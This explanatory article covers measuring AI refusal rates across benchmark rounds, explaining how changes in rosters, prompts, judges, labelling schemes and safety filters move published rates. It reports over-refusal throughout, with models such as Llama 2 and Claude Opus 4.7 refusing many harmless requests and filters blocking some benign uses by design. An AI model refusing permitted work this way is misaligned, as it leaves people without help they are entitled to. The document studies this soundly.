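# Comparing AI model refusal rates across evaluation rounds when the models and judges change

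## What a refusal rate measures and why two rounds may not be comparable

A refusal benchmark is a standard list of requests that researchers send to AI language models to count how often the models decline. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for a crime. As a side effect, the models also refuse harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. Some benchmarks measure refusals of forbidden requests, some measure refusals of harmless ones, and a few measure both.

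Many of these benchmarks run in rounds. Each round has its own date, list of models (the roster), prompts, settings and judge, which is the model, program or person that labels each response as a refusal or not. The headline figure is the refusal rate, the share of responses that the judge labelled as refusals. Readers naturally compare the latest rate with the previous one, and some projects exist for that purpose. SpeechMap, which tests whether models will write contentious speech on request, has the stated aim of measuring trends over time. It also expects to replace its judge, a commercial model, because the model's owner will one day withdraw it.

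### From prompt to percentage

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a small early benchmark of 250 safe questions worded like dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (stop a running computer program). The researchers put each question to several models. Three members of the research team then sorted the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, with two people labelling each response. The annotators agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the model, and settled the rest by discussion. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message), fully refused 95 of the 250 questions, a rate of 38%. It refused the question about the can of coke because it misinterpreted it as a question about illegal drugs.

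Hand labelling is impractical for large benchmarks. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models using a set of 80,000 harmless prompts, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts. It searched responses to the full set for stock refusal phrases and used GPT-4 to label responses to the hard and toxic prompts. Using a language model as the judge is now common, and researchers usually check its labels against another source. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) is typical. It used GPT-4o as the judge and a second judge from another model family for 270 responses. The two agreed on 95.2% of the responses that the second judge processed. Some of the second judge's calls failed on safety grounds, so the agreement figure excludes the responses that may be hardest to judge.

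### When a lower rate is good news

Whether a refusal is a success or an error depends on the prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page presents a benchmark of 939 requests that a model should decline, so a falling refusal rate on it would be a warning. A falling rate is an improvement on the safe prompts in XSTest, where every refusal is an over-refusal, meaning the model refused a harmless request. Because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, Röttger and colleagues added 200 unsafe ones that contrast with them through minimal edits, such as replacing a Python process with a person as the thing to be killed.

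Readers need refusal rates on both harmless and toxic prompts to judge whether a model has improved. Three successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo refused 57.4%, 38.4% and 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Those figures alone would suggest steady progress, but the latest version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the model refuses fewer harmless prompts but answers more toxic ones.

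A score that combines harmless and toxic prompts can hide how often a model refuses. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, each model's score is its average over a sample of 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts. A model gets 1 for answering a harmless prompt or refusing a toxic one, and 0 otherwise. A model that refused everything would therefore score exactly 0.5, and so would a model that refused nothing. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B both score 0.5, probably because they refused almost everything, since they refused 99.8% and 96.0% of the hard harmless prompts in the main study.

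The evidence is mixed on whether a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts predicts its rate on toxic ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two, which suggests that a model's caution extends to both. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different models and measured different things. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a failure on a toxic prompt only when the response was itself unsafe, so a model that answered by correcting a hateful premise passed without refusing. In a trend, a change in refusals of harmless prompts is weak evidence of a change on harmful ones, so both have to be measured.

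### The rate as an average of labels

The arithmetic behind the headline is simple. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take audio input, defines its over-refusal rate as the number of benign prompts refused divided by the number of benign prompts, and its true-refusal rate as the same share for harmful prompts. Averaged over a whole roster, the published rate in round $t$ is

$$R_t=\frac{1}{|M_t|\,|P_t|}\sum_{m\in M_t}\;\sum_{p\in P_t} J_t\big(p,\;r_m(p;\,s_t)\big)$$

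Here $M_t$ is the roster of models, $P_t$ is the set of prompts, and bars around a set give its size. $r_m(p;s_t)$ is the response of model $m$ to prompt $p$ under settings $s_t$. The judge $J_t$ scores that response 1 if it is a refusal and 0 otherwise. Some benchmarks also ask each question several times and average over the repeats, but this makes no essential difference.

Every symbol on the right-hand side can differ between rounds, and each can move the rate with the others standing still.

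The choice of models in the roster $M_t$ can strongly affect the average refusal rate, because models differ so much. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models in May 2026, and overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. On the benign third of the prompts, the mean of the 19 per-model rates is about 18%. Without Kimi K2.6, it is 14%. A later round that omitted only that model would therefore report a four-point fall in over-refusal even if no model had changed.

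Most readers believe a refusal rate shows the model's behaviour, $r_m$. That behaviour can change while the model's name stays the same, if a developer updates the model or puts a new filter in front of it.

The prompts $P_t$ matter about as much as the roster. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often Airavata, a small Indian model, refused benign prompts from four benchmarks. It refused 50.0% on ToxiGen, 40.7% on OR-Bench, 1.6% on XSTest and 0.6% on BOLD, so it has no single over-refusal rate. Selecting prompts that other models have refused can also raise the rate. Cui and colleagues admitted a prompt to their hard set only if at least three leading models had refused it. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set of 80,000 prompts and 99.8% of the hard set. The judge also changed from phrase matching on the full set to GPT-4 on the hard set, so the choice of prompts may not explain the whole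 difference.

Changing the judge $J_t$ can reverse a finding. In a side study on system prompts, Weidener and colleagues used substitutes for two of their three usual judges, which were unavailable. On a first pass, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3% of prompts with no system prompt and 77.2% under an instruction to refuse when in doubt, so the instruction seemed to reduce refusals. But one substitute judge had labelled 58.1% of the responses it saw "non-responsive", which the first pass counted as refusal. The other two judges used that label for 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses. When the team read the disputed responses, they found long technical answers. Without the faulty label, R1 refused 15.0% of prompts with no system prompt and 31.1% under the instruction, so the instruction increased refusals. A judge's errors may also not show in the overall rate. When SpeechMap changed judges,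 its overall rate hardly moved, but the rates for some individual models shifted by several points.

Settings, $s_t$, cover everything about how the benchmark calls a model, including the system prompt, the reasoning mode and the access path (app, API or hosting service). In the same side study, Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of 36 prompts under three of the system prompts, but 86.7% of its responses were refusals under the fourth, which told it to refuse when in doubt. Other settings can have much less effect. When Cui and colleagues raised temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's wording, from 0 to 1, the rate for Claude 3 Haiku went from 96.2% to 95.5%.

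### Five terms and a small example

Suppose a benchmark tests models A, B and C on 100 prompts in spring. In autumn, it tests B, C and D on 80 of those prompts and 20 new ones.

The matched panel is the set of models tested in both rounds, here B and C. The common prompts are those used unchanged in both rounds, here the 80 remaining prompts. An anchor set is a fixed set of responses with human labels that every judge scores, so that the judges can be compared. In this example, it has 100 responses, and people labelled 20 of them as refusals. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals. If the autumn judge labels 18 of the 20 as refusals, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of true non-refusals that the judge labels as non-refusals. If it labels 76 of the other 80 as non-refusals, its specificity is 95%.

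This judge would report 22 refusals where people found 20. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so a judge can get the rate about right while misclassifying individual responses. The example also depends on people being able to tell which responses are refusals. Often they can, but some responses comply only partially. In the Do-Not-Answer data, for instance, GPT-4 declines to help a drunk driver avoid conviction and then lists steps for doing so.

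### Why total replacement leaves the cause unknown

In the worst case, a benchmark's maintainers replace every model and the judge between rounds. Such a benchmark might report a refusal rate of 30% in one round and 20% in the next, with 1,000 responses in each. For simplicity, the prompts and settings stay the same in this example.

One account is that behaviour changed. Both judges label every response correctly, the old models refused 300 times and the new ones 200.

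The other explanation is that only the judge changed. In that case, both rosters refused 200 times, and the new judge labeled every answer correctly. The old judge identified all 200 refusals but also mislabeled 100 of the 800 other answers as refusals, perhaps because they opened with a warning. It therefore had a specificity of 87.5% and reported 300 refusals.

The table sets out the four possible pairings of models and judge. The benchmark ran only two of them.

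| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old models | 30% (published) | 30% if behaviour changed; 20% if the judge changed |
| New models | 20% if behaviour changed; 30% if the judge changed | 20% (published) |

The two accounts give the same values for both published cells and differ only in the two that nobody measured, so the published figures cannot show which account is right. Collecting a million responses per round would make the 30% and 20% more precise but would not explain the gap. The published figures don't even show whether refusals rose or fell. If the old models truly refused 100 times in 1,000 responses, and the old judge caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 200 of the other 900, the benchmark would still have published 30%. If the new judge's 20% is accurate, refusals would then have doubled while the published rate fell by a third.

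The maintainers could have separated the effects of the two changes by keeping the old judge for one more round, which would fill the lower left cell. Or they could have had the new judge label the old models' stored responses, which would fill the upper right cell. The second option, called rejudging, is usually more practical because it needs only an archive and does not depend on the old judge, which its owner may have withdrawn. Suppose rejudging gives a refusal rate of 26%. Then 4 of the 10 points come from the change of judge on the old responses, and the other 6 are the difference between the old and new models as measured by the new judge.

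Each kind of overlap between rounds solves only part of the problem. If a new judge scores the same models, changes in behaviour are still mixed with changes in labelling, and keeping the same judge doesn't correct for harder prompts. If models, judges, prompts and settings all change, there are sixteen combinations of old and new, and two ordinary rounds observe only two of them. Weidener and colleagues seem to have planned for this. They kept one of their usual judges on the substitute panel as an overlap, and their rules for new versions of the benchmark provide for "bridge snapshots" across major breaks.

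### Three questions a reader may be asking

"Are models refusing less?" can mean at least three things, and how much two rounds must overlap to be compared depends on which one the reader wants to know.

The narrowest question is whether *this model* has changed. To answer it, evaluators must run the same model in both rounds, with the same prompts and settings, and have one judge label both sets of responses. The answer also depends on whether "model" means the weights alone or the weights with their recommended system prompt. After criticism of Llama 2's refusals, its developers stopped recommending its original system prompt as the default. Röttger and colleagues tested the same weights with and without that prompt, and full refusals of safe questions fell from 38% with it to 14% without it. Someone who followed the developers' recommendation would therefore have found the model much more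 helpful, even though the weights had not changed.

A customer is more likely to ask whether *this developer's current model* has changed. A matched panel can't answer that, because the newest model has no earlier round. The comparison instead depends on using the same prompts, judge and settings for each version. Weidener and colleagues did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Version 4.5 refused 32.9% of benign prompts, version 4.6 refused 33.3% and version 4.7 refused 76.6%. By majority vote over repeated trials, 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. I don't see how the judge or the prompts could explain a jump like that, though either the model itself or a filter on Anthropic's side could have caused it. "Current model" is also ambiguous, because refusal rates can differ between a developer's models and between settings of the same model. Anthropic's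 Sonnet 4.6, in the same round as Opus 4.7, refused 32.3%. On SpeechMap, where a high score means compliance, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning on and 62.6% with it off.

A headline average seems to answer the broadest question, which is whether the typical model on the market has changed. Answering that question requires a rule for which models to include, applied the same way in each round, and a decision about what "typical" means. A matched panel can mislead here because the models present in both rounds are necessarily the older ones. The choice of average also matters. In the RefusalBench figures for benign prompts, the mean refusal rate is about 18% but the median is 3.0%, because a handful of very cautious models account for most of the mean. Neither figure is weighted by how many people use each model.

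## What counts as a refusal and where it happens

Calculating a refusal rate requires a rule that classifies every response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The rule has to cover responses that both refuse and help, and requests that a filter stopped before the model could answer.

### One response under four schemes

Suppose a user is locked out of their garden shed and asks a model how to pick the lock. The model replies that it can't help with picking locks and recommends a locksmith. It ends by explaining that such locks open when a small wrench keeps light pressure on the cylinder while a pick lifts each pin.

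The simplest way to label a response is to search it for stock phrases such as "I can't help with". A program records a refusal if it finds one, regardless of what follows. Phrase matching always gives the same text the same label, which helps when comparing rounds, but it can miss refusals that a new model words differently.

If a judge can only label responses as refusal or compliance, its instructions determine how it labels a mixed response, where the model declines but still gives useful information. A judge told to check whether the model declined will label it a refusal, while one told to check whether the user got useful information will label it compliance. If the instructions don't cover mixed responses, each new judge may label them differently.

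SpeechMap uses a third label for mixed responses. Its labels are "complete", "evasive" and "denial", and the shed response would be "evasive". That label is hard to apply consistently, and responses moved in and out of it when SpeechMap changed judges.

Weidener and colleagues use five labels in RefusalBench:

- compliance
- partial compliance, which addresses the task but leaves out substantive parts and adds caveats
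- indirect refusal, which deflects or answers a narrower or altered request
- direct refusal
- non-responsive, for text that is off-topic, cut off or empty for reasons other than safety

The shed response is probably partial compliance, though a judge could defend indirect refusal.

| Scheme | Label for the shed response | Does it count as a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Refusal | Yes |
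| Two labels | Refused or complied | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| Three labels | Evasive | Depends on where "evasive" goes |
| Five labels | Probably partial compliance | Not in RefusalBench's main rate |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September, describes a test in which the model declined to give an injection dose and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic was grading for harm and flagged many such responses as failures because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Phrase matching would probably have recorded them as refusals, which count as successes on harmful prompts.

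Phrase matching can also miss refusals. Weidener and colleagues compared a program that searched the first 600 characters of each response with their panel of judge models, on a sample of 150 prompts. The two agreed on 97.3% of the responses. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that only the panel caught. The program never labeled a response a refusal when the panel did not, so responses like the one about the shed may be rare on those prompts.

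### How merging labels changes a rate

To calculate a single refusal rate from three labels, evaluators have to count evasive responses as either compliance or refusals. Suppose 100 responses in spring consist of 60 complete, 25 evasive and 15 denials, and 100 in autumn consist of 55 complete, 35 evasive and 10 denials. The refusal rate falls from 15% to 10% if evasive responses count as compliance, but rises from 40% to 45% if they count as refusals.

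Both calculations are correct. The model declines outright less often and hedges more often. Readers can see this only if the maintainers publish all three shares.

### RefusalBench and hedged help

RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 matched bundles. Each bundle contains three versions of one protein-design task, which differ mainly in the target protein. In one bundle, the model is asked to design a protein that binds to a human receptor (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a bacterial toxin on a US control list (dual-use, meaning the work could serve research or harm). Because the task is the same, a difference in refusals within a bundle should mostly reflect the target.

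Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt five times to each of the 19 models, which gave 13,389 labelled responses. Three judge models labelled each response, except for those from a model added late, which had two judges. The researchers used the majority label. Their main measure, strict refusal, counts both direct and indirect refusals. The strict refusal rate averaged 20.0% on benign prompts, 33.6% on borderline ones and 41.8% on dual-use ones.

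When all three judges chose different labels, the most restrictive one was used. Of the 257 such responses, 256 were labeled as some kind of refusal or as non-responsive. Any three different labels out of these five must include at least one of those restrictive labels, which the tie rule then selects. The result is therefore weak evidence for Weidener and colleagues' conclusion that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal, although only 2% of responses are affected.

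The definition of strict refusal also varies within the paper. In the methods, Weidener and colleagues count direct refusals and non-responsive replies. In the results, they count direct and indirect refusals, and in a supplementary note they describe the main rate as including all three categories. The three definitions give similar rates for the whole roster (30.4%, 30.2% and 31.5%), but for GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts they give 31.0%, 42.1% and 45.9%.

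How partial compliance is counted makes a larger difference. On dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a strict refusal rate of 17.0% and Grok 4.20 has one of 81.7%. Gemini partially complied in another 64.3% of its responses, and Grok in 2.1%. Counting partial compliance as refusal raises the rates to 81.3% and 83.8%, which nearly closes the gap between the two models.

Weidener and colleagues report that models rank almost identically whether or not partial compliance counts as refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Their breakdown for dual-use prompts implies a lower correlation of about 0.9. DeepSeek R1 never refused those prompts under the strict definition, so it ranks last of the 19 models. But it partially complied with 36.2% of them, and counting those responses as refusals moves it up to eleventh.

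Excluding Llama 3.3 70B, which served as a control, nine of 18 models fit a pattern that Weidener and colleagues describe as hedging but helping. These models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least 10%. A measure with only two labels would group them with models that simply comply. GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each partially complied with 11.5% of the prompts, so raising the threshold from 10% to 15% would reduce the count from nine to seven.

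It is also unclear what the hedging means. Only about a third of the 540 partial responses from these nine models had a safety-related reason, so many of the others may contain only ordinary scientific caveats. Nobody has yet assessed how dangerous the help in these responses was. Weidener and colleagues note that it could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards harmless information.

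### Why Youden's J gives a different ranking

Youden's J is a measure from medical testing that scores how well a test separates two groups. Applied to refusals, it is

$$J = T - F$$

where $T$ is the share of prompts a model should refuse that it does refuse, and $F$ is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything it should and nothing else scores 1. One that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often scores 0, and one that refuses harmless prompts more often has a negative score. In their main analysis, Weidener and colleagues use dual-use prompts for $T$ and benign prompts for $F$.

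| Model | Overall refusal rate | Dual-use ($T$) | Benign ($F$) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 33.3% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.004 |

Grok is seventh by refusal rate but first by $J$. The rankings differ because any refusal raises the refusal rate, while refusals of benign prompts lower $J$. Kimi and Llama are at opposite ends of the ranking by refusal rate but have almost the same $J$, because neither distinguishes much between benign and harmful prompts. With equal numbers of harmless and toxic prompts, the combined OR-Bench score is $J$ rescaled to $(1+J)/2$, so a model that refuses everything gets 0.5.

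$J$ depends on which prompts a model ought to refuse. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench describe legitimate research, and a reader who thinks models should answer them won't count refusing them as a success. Weidener and colleagues also calculate a second version of $J$, with $T$ taken from 15 plainly dangerous prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.132 on the main version and 0.922 on the second. Their live leaderboard ranks models by the second version, so Gemini is third there and eighth in the paper.

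The second version also combines two labelling schemes, phrase matching for the 15 dangerous prompts and the panel for the benign ones. Maintainers who publish $J$ over time should therefore state which version they use and report $T$ and $F$ alongside it. Without $T$ and $F$, readers can't tell whether a higher $J$ comes from more refusals of dangerous prompts or fewer refusals of benign ones.

### Refusals by the model and refusals by a filter

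Developers can train a model to refuse and also put a filter in front of it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different filters, and only Fable is open to the general public. For cybersecurity, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic to Fable. It passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

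These filters block some legitimate work by design. In its system card, Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to keep blocking "some benign or borderline uses", though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic sets the classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

A filter can account for many of the refusals a benchmark records. In RefusalBench, 2,218 of the 2,223 strict refusals by Anthropic's models (99.8%) carry the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues think this points to a few standard refusal templates rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. The coding rules weaken that argument, because they automatically gave this code to any response marked as filtered. The filter marks are better evidence, since every refusal from Anthropic's models on the 15 plainly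 dangerous prompts came back as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute their estimated provider effect, an odds ratio of about 21 for Anthropic's models, to the access path as a whole and not to the model weights.

After launch, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to trigger on far fewer benign requests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A benchmark of biology prompts run before and after that update could show a large drop in over-refusal even though the model's name and weights had not changed.

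Because of the filter, a developer and an outside benchmark can also publish very different refusal rates for the same model. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts through the API and 0.34% in the claude.ai app. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so an outside evaluator using the public API could find more refusals on the same prompts.

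### How to code blocks, handovers and errors

When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces, so a blocked request doesn't always end in a refusal. Anthropic considers the resulting performance on cybersecurity tasks so close to Opus 4.8's that it reports no separate capability results for Fable. If a benchmark contained many flagged prompts, the results reported for Fable would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

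On the API, developers have to request handover on each call, and a blocked call without it returns a refusal (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Suppose the filter blocks 30 of 100 prompts, the model answers the other 70, and Opus 4.8 would answer 25 of the 30 blocked prompts. The evaluator would measure a refusal rate of 30% with handover off and 5% with it on.

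Evaluators first need to decide whether they are measuring the model or the service people use. The following codes distinguish the two.

| What came back | For a rate of the service | For a rate of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Refusal | Refusal |
| A filter blocks the request and no other model answers | Refusal, with the filter as its source | Missing |
| A filter blocks the request and another model responds | Label that response and record the handover | Missing |
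| A timeout, rate limit or server error | Retry, then missing | Retry, then missing |
| An empty response with no stated cause | Retry, then a separate code | Retry, then a separate code |
| Off-topic or cut-off text | Non-responsive | Non-responsive |

The API's records contain most of what an evaluator needs to identify where a refusal happened. According to Bricken and colleagues, a filter block and a refusal by the model both arrive as successful calls with "refusal" as the stop reason, so counting failed calls misses both, and counting stop reasons doesn't distinguish them. A separate field can name the filter that acted, though it is sometimes empty. When a request is handed over to an older model, the usage log lists every model that took part. The log is more reliable than the handover marker in the response, because later turns of the conversation can go straight to the older model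 without a marker. A filter can also act partway through an answer. The older model then continues from the partial text, so the response contains output from both models.

An empty response could come from a filter, a network fault or a length limit. Counting it as a refusal could make a technical problem look like a change in the model's behaviour, while dropping it without a record could hide a filter. The best course is to report how many responses were empty and how much they could change the refusal rate. If 1,000 prompts produce 192 refusals and 40 unexplained blanks, the refusal rate among the 960 non-blank responses is 20.0%. Across all 1,000 prompts, it would be 19.2% if none of the blanks were refusals and 23.2% if all of them were.

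When a filter blocks many requests, it may be impossible to measure the model's own refusal rate. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which covers AI agents doing biology tasks, describes some of its estimates as preliminary because so many requests ended in API refusals that few genuine decisions by the agents remained. The requests that get through are also likely to be milder, so the model's refusal rate on them probably understates its rate on the full set.

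### Why "not unsafe" is not a refusal rate

Some developers publish safety scores that look like refusal rates but measure something else. The main metric for disallowed content in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is "not_unsafe", the share of responses that contain no unsafe output under OpenAI's policies. A flat refusal and a helpful answer that leaves out anything dangerous both pass, so the score doesn't show how often the model refused.

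The difference is clear in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model. On difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the score rose from 0.273 in August to 0.926 in October. OpenAI had updated the model to respond with care and guide people towards real-world support, so it would be a mistake to read the October score as a refusal rate and conclude that ChatGPT was turning nearly all of these users away.

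OpenAI also changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. It describes the traditional approach as training a model either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright. In August 2025, it adopted safe completions for GPT-5, which train the model to give the most helpful response that safety policy allows. When an answer could be used for research or for harm, the model can explain the subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous details.

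This changes what a refusal count measures. A two-label judge may record a refusal for the older model, o3, and compliance for GPT-5, although neither gave any dangerous detail. The refusal rate would then fall even though the newer model was no less safe. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning model was both safer and more helpful than o3, which a falling refusal rate could not have shown. On harmless prompts, the rate may exaggerate the improvement, because a cautious partial answer counts as compliance even if the user wanted more.

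Treating every response that isn't a refusal as harmful is also a mistake. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) counted both non-refusals and harmful responses to attack prompts on Google's Gemma models. Treating all non-refusals as harmful overstated harm by two to three times, and by six to sixteen times for prompts developed against one generation and replayed on another. Many of the responses were relevant to the request but harmless. A benchmark that makes claims about both refusal and harm therefore needs a separate label for each.

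### Mapping old labels onto new ones

Maintainers who change labelling schemes between rounds can still compare the rounds if both sets of labels reduce to the same categories. An old label maps onto a new one only if every response with the old label would get that new label. Several old labels can merge into one new label, but splitting an old label requires relabelling its responses.

Four of RefusalBench's five labels map fairly well onto a three-label scheme: compliance becomes "complete", partial compliance and indirect refusal become "evasive", and direct refusal becomes "denial". The fifth label, for non-responsive replies, stays separate. Judges may still apply matching definitions differently, so the maintainers should label a sample of responses under both schemes and check that the mapping holds.

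Comparing rates is harder when the number of labels goes from two to three. If the old instructions gave every mixed response the same label, the maintainers can merge "evasive" into that label and compare the rates. If the instructions let the judge decide each mixed response, the maintainers can only narrow the new round's refusal rate under the old scheme to a range between $D$, the share of denials, and $D+E$, where $E$ is the share of evasive responses.

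Suppose the old round had a refusal rate of 30%. If the new round has 20% denials and 25% evasive responses, its comparable rate is between 20% and 45%, depending on how many evasive responses count as refusals, so refusals may have risen or fallen. If the new round has 35% denials, the rate rose no matter how many evasive responses count, setting aside sampling error and other judge errors.

Old labels can't be mapped onto new ones if they measured a different property. A "not unsafe" score can't be converted into a refusal rate, because safe answers and refusals both count as "not unsafe". Labels from phrase matching don't map reliably onto a judge's labels either, because a response containing "I can't" may be a denial, an evasion or a full answer. Old records that don't distinguish filter blocks from technical errors have the same problem.

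If the old responses still exist, the maintainers should rejudge them under the new scheme. Cui and colleagues released the raw responses for a sample of OR-Bench along with the phrase-matched labels, so other researchers can regrade the responses with a language model. If the old responses are gone, the maintainers should mark a break in series and start a new trend under the new labels.

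## How a new judge moves the rate

In 2026, SpeechMap replaced its judge and relabeled every stored response with the new one. The models, prompts and responses stayed the same, so any difference between the two sets of labels comes from the judge. The archive holds 569,000 responses from 269 models, which is enough to show how the effect varies from model to model.

### Choosing the replacement

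The project changed judges to save money. The old judge, a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, cost an average of $9.91 per model tested, and judging made up about a third of the project's spending. The new judge, xAI's Grok-4.1-fast with reasoning turned off, costs $0.66 per model.

SpeechMap had three other criteria for the new judge. It wanted a commercial model, because it had found the hosting of open models unreliable and small purpose-trained classifiers poor at edge cases. The judge's own moderation filter could not block any of the responses, and its scores had to stay close to the existing ones. That last criterion partly explains the small average shift, so the shift is not independent evidence that either judge is accurate.

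To compare candidate judges, SpeechMap took 400 responses that GPT-4o had already labelled, 100 from each scoring category. The categories are "complete", "evasive", "denial" and, it seems, a small fourth one that holds about 0.6% of the archive. SpeechMap also included 100 "complete" responses to the questions that models answer least often. These are probably the most offensive texts in the archive, so they were a good test of whether a candidate's filter would block them.

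That test matters because some judges decline to rate some responses. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance-rating task, while another declined none. The missing verdicts are unlikely to be a random sample. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests whether judges can spot human rights violations in model responses. The safety filter of one judge, Fanar, blocked mostly responses that contained violations. On a refusal benchmark, a filter like that would remove compliant responses and raise the refusal rate. If 300 of 1,000 responses are refusals and the filter blocks 50 of the others, the rate rises from 30% to 31.6%.

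Most candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o on slightly under 80% of the test responses. In many of the disputed cases, several candidates chose the same alternative label. SpeechMap reviewed 60 of these responses and corrected GPT-4o's reference labels where it thought they were wrong, mostly by moving responses into or out of "evasive". It then chose Grok-4.1-fast for its low price and its high agreement with the corrected set.

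### Large flows and a small net change

About 31,000 labels (5%) changed across the whole archive. The overall share of "complete" responses fell only slightly, from 63.76% to 63.62%, because 11,202 responses lost that label while 10,379 gained it.

About 97% of the label changes were into or out of "evasive", and only 849 responses switched between "complete" and "denial". Grok relabelled roughly 35% of the responses that GPT-4o had called evasive, but only 3% of those GPT-4o had labelled "complete" or "denial". This helps explain why the judges agreed much less on the test set, where at least a fifth of responses were evasive, than on the archive, where 7% are. A chart of how often models are evasive would therefore need to mark a break where the judge changed, even though the overall "evasive" share rose by only 0.15 percentage points.

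The shifts for individual models were much larger than the shift in the average.

| Model | "Complete" share, GPT-4o as judge | "Complete" share, Grok-4.1-fast as judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini 128k | 53.7% | 64.3% | +10.6 |
| Mistral Small (January 2025) | 62.7% | 70.4% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 80.4% | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.5% | 50.7% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 67.5% | −5.7 |
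| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9% | 29.0% | −5.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 20.8% | −6.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.5% | 74.6% | −8.0 |

The ranking of some models changed with the judge. Gemma 3 12B scored 10.4 points higher than Mistral Small when GPT-4o was the judge, but 2.9 points lower when Grok was.

Anthropic's lab score fell from 42.9 to 39.3 even though its models' behaviour had not changed, and the company dropped from 19th to 20th place. Only three other labs' scores moved by more than a point. xAI was not among them, so there is no obvious sign that Grok favours xAI's models, although xAI's scores were already so high that they had little room to rise.

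### Were the shifts minor?

SpeechMap concluded that the shifts were "minor and not consequential" to its aim of monitoring trends, which is right for the average over all 269 models. It also relabelled everything and kept the old labels, so anyone who uses its current data can compare old and new models under one judge.

The conclusion is less convincing for a single model or lab, which many readers will look up. Models' "complete" shares moved by an average of 1.0 point, up or down, but several Claude models lost about six points. A reader comparing Claude scores published before and after the switch could easily conclude that Anthropic had made its models more restrictive.

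The new judge may also have changed the slope of the trend. SpeechMap found the biggest gains mainly among older, smaller and less capable models. Suppose early models average 60% and recent ones 66% under the old judge, and the new judge raises the early average by two points and lowers the recent one by two. The overall average stays at 63%, but the rise over time shrinks from six points to two. The real pattern is less regular, since two Qwen models from February 2026 were also among the biggest gainers. SpeechMap could determine whether the slope changed by plotting the trend under each judge, since it has both judges' labels for the same responses.

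The reference set can't show which judge is more accurate. GPT-4o supplied the original labels, and SpeechMap reviewed them only where the candidates broadly agreed on another answer. If the candidates made the same mistake as GPT-4o, or disagreed about how to correct it, the mistake stayed in the set. Every candidate's score improved after the review, which SpeechMap expected because the review had moved the labels towards the candidates' consensus. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Having people label a random sample without seeing any judge's answer would have been a stronger check.

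### Errors that depend on the model being judged

Subtracting the average shift from every score would have removed almost none of the effect of changing the judge. The average shift was 0.14 points, while the standard deviation of the shifts across models was 1.8 points. After the correction, Claude Haiku 4.5 would still be six points below its old score, and Phi-3 Mini would be more than ten points above its old score.

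The likely explanation is that models write in different styles and judges' labels depend on style as well as substance. SpeechMap suspects that Grok labels garbled or low-quality responses as compliant more often than GPT-4o did. Small, old models produce many such responses. A correction estimated on those models would be wrong for Claude, whose scores moved in the opposite direction.

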